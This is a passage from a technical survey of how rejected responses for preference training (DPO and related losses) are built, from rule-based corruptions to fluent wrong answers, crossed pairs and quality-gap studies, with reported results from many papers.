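The same researchers then tried a schedule that gradually shifts weight from the chosen half to the rejected half. For Qwen3-1.7B, standard DPO won 72.1% of comparisons with the model before DPO, while several versions of the schedule won between 83.6% and 87.9%. For Llama3-8B, standard DPO won 67.1% and the schedule won between 69.5% and 77.5%. This seems to conflict with the finding that removing the chosen half late is harmful, because the schedule can end with the rejected half alone. However, the researchers selected the best checkpoint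 on separate validation prompts, so the winning models may come from before the chosen half was fully removed. The win rates are also not adjusted for length, so longer answers could account for part of the gain.

In another run, the researchers sampled new response pairs from the current Qwen3-1.7B before every update and labeled them with a reward model. The two halves of the gradient switched roles in this run too, so sampling rejected responses on-policy doesn't by itself change when they help shape the final model.

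## Experiments with negatives made by rule-based corruption

Researchers trained models against corrupted sentences almost two decades before DPO. Those models were tiny by current standards, so their scores are only of historical interest, but the experiments remain useful because they varied the type of corruption and kept the rest of the training the same.

### Deleting and swapping words

Smith and Eisner (2005), in *Contrastive Estimation*, trained a program to mark each word of a sentence as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. The program had no labelled examples, only raw newspaper text and a dictionary of the tags that each word can take. The usual method for this problem, expectation-maximisation (EM), makes the observed sentences as likely as possible at the expense of every other possible sentence. Smith and Eisner made each sentence compete with a much smaller set, its neighbourhood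 $N(x)$, which contains the sentence itself and corrupted copies of it. Training maximises

$$P(x \mid N(x)) = \frac{p(x)}{\sum_{x' \in N(x)} p(x')}$$

where $p(x)$ is the model's probability for the sentence, summed over all the ways of tagging it. With a single corrupted copy $x'$, the fraction equals $\sigma(\log p(x) - \log p(x'))$. If one sets $\beta = 1$ in the DPO loss and drops the reference model, what remains is minus the logarithm of the same expression.

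Their example was the sentence "Natural language is a delicate thing". One neighbourhood contained every copy with one word missing, and another contained every copy with two adjacent words swapped. The table shows the percentage of ambiguous words the program tagged correctly after training on 96,000 words. Guessing would give 35.1%, and a similar model trained on labelled text reached 97.2%.

| What the sentence competes with | Correct tags |
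|---|---|
| Every word sequence of the same length | 78.9% |
| Copies with one word deleted or two adjacent words swapped | 75.2% |
| Copies with two adjacent words swapped | 74.7% |
| All possible sentences (EM) | 60.9% |
| Copies with one word deleted | 59.9% |
| Copies with a run of words deleted | 57.3% |

Swapping beat EM by about 14 points, while deletion scored slightly below EM. Smith and Eisner attribute this to the fact that deleting a word often does little damage. Two of the six words in their example can be deleted without making the sentence ungrammatical, whereas every swap makes it ungrammatical. Deleting runs of words gave the worst result, even though it produces far more negatives than swapping does.

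The same-length neighbourhood scored highest here but relied heavily on the dictionary. In a second experiment, Smith and Eisner allowed any tag for words that occurred fewer than three times and let the model use spelling clues such as suffixes. With the best settings chosen in hindsight, the loss of dictionary entries lowered accuracy over all words from 91.9% to 73.6% for the same-length neighbourhood, but only from 90.9% to 89.5% for swaps. Most sequences of the same length contain different words, so a model can account for the real sentence by learning which words are common. A swapped copy contains the same words as the original, so the model can prefer the original only for its word order, which parts of speech help to predict. Because the model can tell the original from its corrupted copies only by their differences, the choice of corruption determined which regularity it learned.

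Gimpel and Bansal (2014) pointed out in *Weakly-Supervised Learning with Cost-Augmented Contrastive Estimation* that some swaps are harmless too. They extended the method so that the worst corrupted copies have the most influence on training. One version measures how bad a copy is by counting the new pairs of adjacent words that the corruption creates, and another gives more weight to pairs to which a simple language model assigns low probability.

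Rasooli and Parthasarathy (2018), in *Entity-Aware Language Model as an Unsupervised Reranker*, instead favoured fluent negatives. They worked on a voice assistant for music requests, in which a speech recogniser produces several transcriptions and a second model, the reranker, selects one. Training a reranker normally requires recordings that people have transcribed, but they used only text. They imitated the recogniser's mistakes by replacing random words with similar-sounding ones, so that "jim dandy's near me" became "gym dandies near me". They generated 30 corrupted versions of each sentence and kept the five with the highest probability under a simple language model, because the recogniser's real candidates are fairly fluent. They then trained on only the million sentences, out of 5.2 million, whose corrupted versions were the most fluent.

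On the test recordings, the share of wrong words was 11.56% with a neural language model alone and 11.12% with the reranker added. The reranker also used a 13-million-entry database of songs and artists, and Rasooli and Parthasarathy report no run without the fluency filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown. Still, the two ways of selecting negatives suit their purposes. Ungrammatical copies help a model learn grammar, but learning to reject them would improve a reranker little because its input seldom includes such text.

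### Corrupted digits

Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024), in *PORT*, used corruption to make preference pairs for mathematical reasoning. They started from the training set of GSM8K, which has 7,473 school problems with worked solutions, and proceeded as follows:

1. They split each solution into steps. The prompt is the question plus the correct steps so far, and the chosen response is the next correct step.
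2. To make the rejected response, they replaced every digit in that step with a random digit from 0 to 9 and left all other characters alone. "5 boxes of 12 eggs make 5 × 12 = 60" might become "3 boxes of 81 eggs make 7 × 40 = 26".
3. If the result happened to match the correct step, they drew new digits. Steps without digits produced no pair.
4. They first trained the model to imitate the correct steps (supervised fine-tuning) and then ran DPO on the pairs with $\beta = 0.2$.

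The next table shows results for Falcon2-11B. AQuA contains harder, multiple-choice algebra problems, and ARC-Challenge contains science questions.

| Training | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.66 | 31.50 | 76.11 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55.43 | 30.71 | 75.60 |
| DPO, correct step with random digits | 58.91 | 35.04 | 76.02 |
| DPO, three such negatives per chosen step | 59.29 | 33.07 | 76.79 |
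| DPO, Gemma-2B-it's step with random digits | 53.68 | 29.92 | 75.94 |
| DPO, Llama-7B's step with random digits | 56.10 | 30.71 | 77.05 |
| DPO, trained Falcon's own step with random digits | 55.65 | 33.46 | 76.28 |
| DPO, one negative from the correct step and one from Llama-7B | 56.55 | 32.68 | 77.47 |

With one negative per step, GSM8K accuracy rose from 54.66% for the original model to 58.91%, a relative gain of 7.77%. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for 0.77 points of the increase, and DPO added the other 3.48, or about 46 of the 1,319 test problems. On AQuA, the DPO model answered 11 more of the 254 questions correctly than the supervised fine-tuned model. ARC-Challenge showed no benefit, as the trained model answered one fewer of the 1,172 questions correctly than the original model. Lahlou and colleagues suspect that ARC-Challenge requires different skills.

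The gain also depended on the loss function. On the same pairs, KTO and ORPO, two alternatives to DPO, reached 54.59% and 55.42% on GSM8K, no better than supervised fine-tuning. With Mistral-7B as the starting model instead, every method of making negatives raised accuracy above the model's original 38.51%.

Every DPO row in the table involves corrupted digits, including the rows where weaker models wrote the rejected steps. Weak models sometimes write a correct next step, so Lahlou and colleagues randomised the digits in their steps too, to avoid labelling correct steps as rejected. The rows therefore differ in who wrote the words around the digits, and they don't compare corruption with the natural mistakes of weaker models. The two responses differed only in their digits when the surrounding words came from the correct solution. GSM8K accuracy was 2.8 to 5.2 points lower when another model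 had written those words, in which case authorship could also separate the responses.

That difference could arise if the model learned to tell chosen from rejected steps by who wrote them rather than by whether they were correct, but Lahlou and colleagues didn't test this. On ARC-Challenge, using Llama-7B's steps as negatives worked better than using corrupted correct steps, and combining the two worked better still. However, the model trained on the combination answered only 16 more questions correctly than the untrained model, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs.

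### Scrambled translations

*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) directly compared scrambled text with natural errors in machine translation. The paper introduced CPO, the method with a likelihood term that Xiao and colleagues later compared with DPO. The researchers normally rejected the lowest-scoring of three translations of each sentence, which still came from a strong system and was often good.

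For comparison, they replaced the rejected translation with a damaged copy of the chosen one, deleting words with a probability of 0.15 (about three words in a 20-word sentence) and swapping nearby words with a probability of 0.3. Translation quality fell substantially on all three measures and in both translation directions.

The result shows that scrambled negatives were worse than natural ones, but not that they were worse than no preference training. The experiment also changed two things at once, because a damaged copy is both less grammatical than a natural translation and more similar to the chosen one. Similarity is less likely to be the cause, since PORT's negatives were also close copies of the chosen responses and they helped. This comparison is only suggestive, because mathematics and translation are very different tasks.

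### Why digits and words behave differently

If a program replaces all five digits in the step "5 × 12 = 60" at random, the new equation has about a 0.4% chance of being true, so the "rejected" label is almost always correct. The wording around the numbers stays fluent, so to prefer the original, the model has to check the numbers against each other or against the problem, which is close to the skill that GSM8K tests.

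Even this corruption leaves some surface features. Replacing digits at random makes one in ten multi-digit numbers start with a zero, and a correct solution hardly ever contains a number like 07. A model can also reject "7 × 40 = 26" without reading the question. The developer partly wants this second shortcut, because correct arithmetic is part of a good answer.

Shuffling the words of the good dinner list leaves the dishes and cooking times unchanged, so the pair carries no information about whether dinners should be vegetarian or take under 30 minutes. The lists differ only in word order, which a fluent model has already mastered, so the pair soon loses its weight in training.

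How deletion affects the dinner list depends on which words are removed. Without the tacos, the list no longer has the three dinners requested, and the model could learn something from that. But if only an adjective is removed, the answer is as good as before, yet it is labeled as worse.

The loss implies that a pair can't teach a distinction on which its two responses agree, and Smith and Eisner's results fit this. The claims that PORT's model learned to check numbers and that scrambled prose teaches little beyond well-formed sentences are inferences. Lahlou and colleagues measured accuracy, not what the model relied on, and the translation experiment measured only translation quality. A better test would corrupt the digits in one copy of a dataset and the words in another, then compare models trained on each.

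### Corrupted fields and wrong options

*EPPC-OASIS* (Fodeh, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where corrupting codes in structured records made almost no difference. A code resembles a digit, since changing one code makes a well-formed record wrong. The result therefore suggests that corrupting a single decisive symbol is not always enough to help.

In one experiment, models were trained to annotate messages between patients and clinicians. Each annotation has a code for the type of communication, a more specific sub-code, and a supporting quote from the message, usually about four words long. The chosen response was the correct set of annotations for a message. To make the rejected response, a program applied one of three edits to the correct set, with equal probability: deleting an annotation, replacing a sub-code with an incorrect one from the same parent code, or shortening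 or extending a quote.

The models were scored by F1, which combines the share of predicted annotations that are correct with the share of correct annotations that the model finds. When all three parts of an annotation had to match, Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.36 after supervised fine-tuning and 60.81 with DPO. This difference is smaller than the standard deviation between the supervised runs (1.05). The other four scores, for individual parts and for code and sub-code together, did not rise. Three other preference losses gave nearly the same results.

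One possible reason is that the training set had only 607 messages, which leaves little for any method to learn from. Another is that the difference between two related sub-codes can be subtle, whereas an equation is either true or false. Fodeh and colleagues acknowledge that some apparent errors may reflect ambiguous annotation boundaries, so a replaced sub-code could be defensible even though training treats it as wrong. Finally, in a version of the model trained with their own method, most of the remaining confusions were between sub-codes with similar meanings. A substitute that only shares a parent code may be one the model would never have produced, and rejecting it would then not correct any mistake.

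The same problem may affect wrong options from multiple-choice tests, which are convenient negatives because they are already written. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (Tanna and Jindal, 2026) used MedQA, a collection of four-option questions from United States medical licensing exams. It trained models to write out the answer, such as a drug name, without seeing the options. The chosen response was the correct option, and the rejected response was one of the three wrong options, drawn at random. The table shows how often the models' answers matched the text of the correct option on 500 test questions.

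| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 56.0% | 68.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5% | 77.5% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.5% | 57.0% | 64.0% |

DPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning on Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B but better on Llama-3.2-3B. However, on a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words, DPO scored lower than supervised fine-tuning on all three models, including Llama (0.113 against 0.124).

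Tanna and Jindal attribute the pattern to what each model already knew. In their view, a model with strong medical knowledge learns little from an arbitrary wrong answer, while a less certain model can still benefit. Llama did start with the lowest accuracy. For Phi and Qwen, the training loss fell to 0.066 and 0.030 around step 400 before rising again. If all pairs had the same margin, each pair's weight would have fallen from 50% at the start to about 6% for Phi and 3% for Qwen, which fits the idea that the pairs were easy.

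The evidence for this explanation is thin, with only three models and one DPO run for each. Phi and Qwen also started almost level but ended 8 and 14.5 points below supervised fine-tuning, respectively. Likelihood displacement could also have contributed, because the names of two related drugs may have similar representations in the model. Tanna and Jindal don't report whether the correct answers became less likely during DPO, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

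### Corruptions modelled on real mistakes

If random substitutions miss the mistakes that a model makes, a developer can record those mistakes and reproduce them. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, did this for extracting structured records from text. They ran the fine-tuned model on held-out examples and matched its records to the correct ones by the words they quoted. For each correct label $\ell$, they then counted how often the model had written another label $\tilde\ell$ instead. The program that makes negatives chooses the replacement with probability

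$$p(\tilde\ell \mid \ell) = \frac{C(\ell, \tilde\ell) + \epsilon}{\sum_{\ell'} \big(C(\ell, \ell') + \epsilon\big)}$$

where $C$ is the count and $\epsilon$ is a small number that keeps unseen confusions possible. If the model had mistaken a method for a task 30 times and for a material five times, the program would choose "task" about six times as often as "material". It also picks frequently confused labels for corruption more often. Other edits remove a record, add a false one, or change a link between records. These synthetic pairs made up 60% of the dataset, and the rest came from ambiguities that experts had identified.

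*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* prefers a weaker model's real mistakes to edits. It discards predictions that differ greatly in size from the correct answer and drops a prompt from training if no valid negative is available. Both approaches keep the rejected response plausible but also make it very similar to the chosen one.

Fodeh, Ma and their co-authors identify a problem with that similarity. Most tokens in a structured record are brackets, field names and other text that both responses share. They argue that DPO spreads its updates over these tokens instead of concentrating on the few that determine whether the record is correct. The opposing updates from the two responses cancel exactly before the first changed field, so any such dilution must come from later tokens. They also warn of likelihood displacement in individual tokens that are correct but about which the model is uncertain.

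Their loss therefore adds a likelihood term for the chosen tokens that the model is unsure about. On SciERC, a dataset of annotated scientific abstracts, the full method improved the scores for labels and links by 11.59% over supervised fine-tuning. That gain reflects both the new loss and the new, realistic negatives, so it doesn't show how much the negatives contributed.

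## Experiments with negatives that are fluent but wrong

Rule-based corruption works on digits, codes and labels because a program can locate them. In prose, no simple rule separates details that matter from those that don't. Developers therefore use language models, which can change an answer's meaning while keeping the text fluent. Depending on the method, the model rewrites the answer, the question, or the prompt attached to a finished pair.

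### Small errors in correct answers

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, had GPT-4o sort the mistakes that Qwen2-7B made on MATH, a set of competition problems. About 75% were slips within a step, such as miscalculations, wrong substitutions and dropped terms. Their method, RISE, puts slips like these into correct solutions:

1. The model samples five solutions to each of about 9,000 problems. Where possible, the researchers keep one solution with the right final answer and one with a wrong answer, which together form an ordinary preference pair.
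2. The same model edits each step of the correct solution. Its instructions are to replace a value, swap two terms or delete one so that the calculation becomes wrong, without mentioning the error. An edit changes around ten tokens.
3. The researchers discard edits that changed too much, then pick one edited step per problem at random for Qwen2 and three for Llama-3.1. The original step is the chosen response and the edited step the rejected one.
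4. They run DPO on both kinds of pairs and add a likelihood term whenever the chosen text becomes less likely than it was under the reference model.

The table shows results for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. HumanEval consists of programming tasks, which the training data did not cover.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 52.2 | 43.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen solutions | 87.8 | 59.1 | 31.1 |
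| DPO, whole solutions only | 88.3 | 58.2 | 45.1 |
| DPO, edited steps only | 88.0 | 58.1 | not reported |
| RISE, both kinds of pairs | 88.4 | 59.9 | 47.5 |

RISE beat supervised fine-tuning by only 0.8 points on MATH, so imitating the correct solutions was enough for most of the gain. The difference was much larger in programming, where supervised fine-tuning lowered the score by 12.8 points and RISE raised it by 3.6. The injected errors can't fully explain that difference, because DPO without them also preserved programming ability.

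The edited steps changed which mistakes the model made. RISE reduced the number of wrong substitutions and dropped terms, but DPO on whole solutions didn't. Misunderstandings of the problem became more common with both methods, as one might expect if a model learns only the distinctions its training pairs contain. The benefit also depends on the model. With the stronger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RISE barely beat ordinary DPO on MATH (75.06 versus 75.00).

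A model can inject errors that are harder to spot than random digits. Suppose a step reads "5 boxes of 12 eggs make 5 × 12 = 60". Changing both twelves to 15 and the total to 75 gives a step with correct arithmetic, and a reader can see that it is wrong only by checking the original problem. The developer doesn't have to specify the type of error. When Xu and colleagues told the model only to introduce an error, MATH accuracy was 59.7, almost the same as with their detailed prompts.

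The labels are less certain than with random digits. Xu and colleagues argue that almost any change to a number or symbol makes a step wrong, but they do not describe checking individual edits. Swapping the terms of 5 × 12, for example, still gives 60, so training would reject a correct step. The chosen steps come from solutions selected by their final answer, so a few of them may also contain errors.

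Corbeil, Dada and colleagues (2025), in *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data*, used a stronger model to inject the errors when training MediPhi, a collection of clinical models with 3.8 billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote 2.5 million medical instructions with example inputs and outputs, and the researchers selected 130,000 of the best. GPT-4o then wrote a marginally wrong version of each selected output to serve as the rejected response. Because GPT-4o wrote both responses, authorship reveals less about which one is rejected than it would with two different models. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO together improved the average benchmark score by 18.9%, but this figure doesn't isolate the contribution of the wrong outputs.

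"Marginally wrong" is a vague description of a rejected response. In a summary of a patient's record, a wrong dose and a misspelt drug name are both marginal errors, but only detecting the wrong dose requires the model to compare the summary with the record. If the aim is to teach accuracy, the injected errors should therefore exclude spelling and grammar mistakes.

### A good answer to a different question

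A developer can create a wrong response without deliberate mistakes by having a model answer a related but different question. The vegan breakfast answer to the dinner request is an example. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) made such negatives for 20,582 human-written instructions. A Mixtral model answered each instruction normally, and this answer became the chosen response. The model then wrote a modified instruction that was "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the original, and a good answer to it. That answer became the rejected response to the original instruction.

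The researchers used these pairs to train a judge, a language model that reads a prompt with two responses, reasons in writing and names the better one. Each round began with a model writing 15 judgments per pair. Mixtral wrote them in the first round, and the latest version of the judge did so in later rounds. For each pair, the researchers kept one judgment that agreed with the pair's label, or dropped the pair if none did. They then trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct to imitate the kept judgments.

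On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known preferences, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 88.3% over five rounds. The same procedure with human-labelled pairs peaked at 87.0%. The gains were smaller on two datasets of human judgments, with agreement rising from 77.8% to 78.9% on MT-Bench and from 65.5% to 71.0% on HelpSteer2.

The researchers also tried asking for a bad answer to the original instruction. With the same instructions and otherwise the same training, this raised the judge's RewardBench accuracy to 80.7%, compared with 83.8% for altered instructions, possibly because a deliberately bad answer often looks bad on its own, while an answer to a nearby question is a real attempt at a good one. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, and a result for judges may not carry over to models that write responses. With DPO, training would lower the probability of an answer that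 the model would seldom have given to the original question, which risks the squeezing effect.

Some labels will be wrong here too. For example, if the modified instruction asks for three vegetarian dinners in under 20 minutes, a good answer to it also meets the original limit of 30 minutes. Dropping pairs whose label matches none of the 15 judgments removes few such cases. Even if each judgment has only a 10% chance of matching a wrong label, the chance that at least one of the 15 does is about 79%.

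One model wrote both answers, but the chosen responses answer questions written by people, and the rejected responses answer questions written by a model. If the model's questions are tidier or favour certain subjects, the answers could also reveal which responses were rejected.

### Revising the model's own answer

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLAIR, a method that creates preference pairs by improving responses instead of corrupting them. CLAIR samples an answer from the model in training and has a stronger model improve it as little as necessary. The improved version becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one. Any mistakes in the rejected response are the model's own, so nobody has to invent them.

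GPT-4-turbo revised answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model being trained. It was told to make each answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy everything that needed no correction. In one example, Llama had written that two of the five restaurants in a table were in Paris, when three were. The revision corrected the count but also added a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". A model trained on this pair could learn to count more carefully, to add promotional remarks, or both.

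For comparison, the researchers built three other datasets from the same 32,000 prompts. In the first, GPT-4-turbo picked the better of two answers from Llama. The second used other models' answers, which a judge had already ranked. In the third, GPT-4-turbo wrote an answer without seeing Llama's, and its answer was always the chosen one.

They also designed a family of losses, anchored preference optimization (APO), that control whether each response becomes more or less likely. For one pair, with $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ as the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, the version called APO-zero is

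$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{zero}} = -\sigma(\hat r_w) + \sigma(\hat r_l)$$

This loss pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, and weights each push separately by $\sigma(\hat r)\,(1-\sigma(\hat r))$. The weight is 0.25 at a reward of 0 and about 0.018 at a reward of 4 or −4. Once the rejected response's reward has fallen to −4, training barely changes it, while a chosen response still at 0 keeps its full weight. Under DPO, both would lose most of their weight at this margin of 4.

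APO-zero suits data in which the chosen responses are better than what the model already writes. If they are worse, making them more likely would do harm. For that case the researchers propose APO-down:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{down}} = \sigma(\hat r_w) - \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$$

It is meant to lower both responses, and the rejected one more.

The next table gives two measures of similarity for each dataset. Word overlap is the number of tokens that appear in both responses divided by the number that appear in either. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one response into the other. The last two columns show the largest percentage-point gain among 18 checkpoints on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of 988 questions with known answers. Llama scored 41.45% before training.

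| Chosen response / rejected response | Word overlap | Edit distance | Gain with DPO | Gain with APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision / Llama's answer (CLAIR) | 43.1% | 1,108 | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Better / worse of two Llama answers | 39.1% | 1,258 | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Better / worse of two answers by other models | 18.1% | 1,203 | +1.10 | +0.80 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer / Llama's answer | 24.4% | 1,607 | −5.00 | −1.70 |

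CLAIR's pairs are the most similar on both measures, but two separate answers from Llama are nearly as similar. The instruction was to make minimal changes, yet CLAIR's pairs differ by an average of 1,108 character changes, far more than it takes to replace one dish in a dinner list.

The first and last rows give the cleanest comparison, because in both datasets GPT-4-turbo wrote or revised every chosen response and Llama wrote every rejected one. DPO gained half a point with the revisions and lost five points with the fresh answers. Supervised fine-tuning on the fresh answers gained 2.45 points, so the loss came from contrasting them with Llama's answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute it to irrelevant differences between the two responses, and authorship is an obvious candidate.

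The evidence that revisions work better than pairs ranked by a judge is weaker. With plain DPO, the judge-ranked pairs led by 3.45 points. With APO-zero, CLAIR's revisions led by 3.0 points, but that is a difference of about 30 questions, and the researchers selected each checkpoint by its score on the same test. On a later version of the benchmark, the lead with APO-zero was only 0.6 points. On AlpacaEval 2, with scores adjusted for length, the judge-ranked pairs led slightly.

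The results support matching the loss to the data. In the dataset of other models' answers, models weaker than Llama had written about 80% of the chosen responses. Training on this dataset with APO-down raised the score by 2.70 points, more than DPO or APO-zero did. When trained on CLAIR's pairs, even the best APO-down checkpoint scored 1.05 points below the untrained model.

### The same response as right and wrong

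RISE always puts the injected error in the rejected response, and CLAIR always puts GPT-4-turbo's changes in the chosen one. A model can therefore learn to recognise the editing instead of judging the answer. Wang and colleagues addressed this in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* by using the same two responses twice, with opposite labels, to form a crossed pair.

For the original request, the good dinner list is the chosen response and the list with one 50-minute dish is the rejected one. The labels swap for a second request, which asks for two quick vegetarian dinners and one that takes about 50 minutes.

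Suppose that the model scores responses without using the prompt, and let $d$ be its score for the good list minus its score for the other. The total loss over the two uses is

$$-\log \sigma(d) - \log \sigma(-d)$$

This is lowest at $d = 0$, where each use contributes $\log 2$, the same as before training. At any other value of $d$, the model ranks one use correctly and the other incorrectly. Fluency, length and authorship are the same in both uses, so the model can't lower the loss by relying on them, only by making its margin depend on the prompt.

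The other constructions give no such guarantee, because each response appears under only one label. Pairs built from altered instructions come close, because the modified instruction already exists and reverses the labels. A developer could use each pair under both instructions, with the labels swapped, for almost no extra work. Counterfactual training of reward models, covered with the audits in the next part of the evidence, uses related contrasts.

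Crossing works only if the failed response is a good answer to some honest request. Most arithmetic errors don't qualify, because no such request makes "5 × 12 = 50" correct. The consistent step with 15 eggs per box qualifies because it would be correct in a problem about boxes of 15.

Wang and colleagues excluded responses with factual or logical errors, unsafe content or missing parts. The second prompt had to request what the response actually contained, and couldn't just drop the requirement the response had broken. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote these prompts and checked the resulting pairs. To test the labels, three people judged each of 200 held-out examples without knowing which response had originally failed. The majority agreed with the reversed preference in 99% of cases.

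Under these rules, only 282 of the 1,443 ordinary pairs gained a reversed partner, for 1,725 pairs in all. A rule that preferred the corrected response whatever the prompt would still be right 84% of the time. But the reversed pairs do limit the margin: if the model used only that distinction, its best margin would be $\log(1443/282)$, or about 1.6, whereas without them it would be infinite.

### Controls for extra data and mismatched prompts

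Wang and colleagues ran controls to find out why adding reversed pairs had raised accuracy under the second prompt to 62.3%. When they added 282 duplicates of ordinary pairs instead, accuracy stayed at 6.8%, so the amount of data wasn't the reason. Reversed pairs whose prompts were made by mechanically changing the broken requirement raised accuracy to 32.9%, so the prompt has to fit the response well for the full effect.

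Even then, the model's average per-token margin under the second prompt rose from −0.349 to just 0.011, which is close to no preference. Under the original prompts, it still ranked every held-out pair correctly, but the margin fell from about 0.54 to 0.29.

Another control shuffled the second prompts among the reversed pairs. Each response still appeared with both labels, but the prompt was no longer the reason for the difference. The table compares scores on three tests of instruction following. The Multi-IF column shows the average score for the third turn of conversations in eight languages.

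| Training | IFBench | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.63 | 87.18 | 69.45 |
| Ordinary pairs | 34.39 | 87.36 | 66.14 |
| With shuffled reversed pairs | 33.16 | 88.28 | 68.32 |
| With matched reversed pairs | 35.46 | 90.27 | 70.48 |

On the third turn, shuffled pairs recovered about half of the difference between ordinary and matched pairs. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from no longer rejecting the same responses every time, even when the prompts don't match. The other half, and all of the improvement on IFBench, required matching prompts.

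Crossing could also teach the model a shortcut. Because Gemini wrote every second prompt, the model could learn to reverse its preference whenever a prompt looked like Gemini's writing. Gemini also wrote the shuffled prompts, so they would support the same shortcut, yet they worked less well than the crossed prompts. This doesn't rule out the shortcut, because Wang and colleagues report the shuffled control only on benchmarks and not on the ranking test.

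The model's ranking accuracy also depended on which kind of requirement the response failed to meet. After training on ordinary pairs alone, the model ranked the responses correctly under the second prompt in only 2.2% of cases where the failure concerned format or structure. It ranked them correctly in six of the ten cases where the response had answered a different question. Ten cases are few, but the pattern fits the earlier finding that reward models easily detect a change of topic. Training with crossed pairs raised accuracy on format and structure to 71.4%.

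Wang and colleagues found milder neglect of the prompt when they repeated the procedure for function calls, in which a model fills in the arguments of a software command. An argument such as a date can be wrong for one request and right for another. Ordinary pairs already gave 75.9% accuracy under the second prompt, and crossed pairs raised this to 82.4%. A wrong argument usually contradicts something stated in the request, which may make the prompt harder to ignore.

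Increasing the number of reversed pairs from about 20% to 30% of the number of ordinary pairs lowered the IFBench score from 35.46 to 32.82, which is below the score with no reversed pairs.

### What happens to the chosen response

Fluent negatives often share most of their text with the chosen response, which raises the risk of likelihood displacement. RISE includes its likelihood term to reduce this risk. Removing the term lowered Qwen2's accuracy by 0.5 points on MATH and 0.2 on GSM8K, so displacement either was mild or did little harm to the answers.

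Wang and colleagues observed displacement directly. With ordinary pairs alone, the average implicit reward of the rejected responses had fallen to −8.83 by step 60, which at their setting of $\beta = 0.1$ is a drop of about 88 in log probability. By step 100, the chosen responses had also become less likely than at the start. With crossed pairs, the chosen responses stayed more likely than at the start, and the probability of the rejected responses fell less. Crossing makes some responses chosen in one context and rejected in another, which may limit how far training can lower their probability across all contexts, although it was not designed to prevent displacement.

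D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked 100 held-out pairs from each of their four datasets. Under DPO, implicit rewards rose at first, then fell towards the low values typical of APO-down. This happened even on datasets whose paired responses had little in common, so similarity can't be the only cause. APO-zero gave the highest rewards for chosen responses on every dataset. A developer who wants the precision of small edits can therefore reduce the risk of such a drop by changing the loss, without making the two responses less alike.

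## Controlled studies of how much worse the rejected response should be

The quality gap, which some papers call the delta, is the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses. The gap is large when the rejected response is a shuffled copy of a good dinner list, and small when it is a list with one 50-minute dish. Researchers disagree about how much the gap matters. Some report that training on pairs with a clear gap can improve a model even when the model already writes better answers than both responses in the pair. Others report that results depend mostly on how good the chosen response is.

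### Learning from two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, make the strongest case for the gap. Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, by whatever measure the developer cares about. The hypothesis is that there are natural preference pairs with $\mu(x,y_w) > \mu(x,y_l)$ that meet two conditions:

1. The chosen response is no better than what the model being trained, the student, can already write. Supervised fine-tuning on it therefore hurts the student or at best does nothing.
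2. Preference training on the pair nevertheless improves the student beyond the quality of the chosen response.

They first tested this by measuring quality as the number of bold section headings in an answer, which a program can count. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per answer.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
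| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three headings reduced its number of headings towards three, but training it to prefer three headings over two made it turn nearly every word into a heading, even though no answer in its training data had more than three. The result supports the hypothesis, but it also shows a risk, because the loss does not limit the increase to three headings. A developer who trains a model to prefer lists of three dinners over lists of two, hoping to teach completeness, could get a model that lists far more than three.

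In a more realistic test, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B Llama model. Because the chosen answers came from the model being trained, they were exactly as good as its own output. The average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while supervised fine-tuning on the same answers lowered it to 62.7 and reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but the drop with reversed labels shows that preference training alone didn't cause it.

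### Two small models against a strong recipe

The large-scale experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model that had completed supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. For the original preference data, its developers had collected answers from strong models, some with over 70 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o score them at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the 271,000 prompts but replaced every response. A small model wrote the chosen responses, the next smaller model in the same family wrote the rejected ones, and nobody checked which was better. The table shows averages over 11 benchmarks.

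| Chosen over rejected | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Several strong models | 63.0 |

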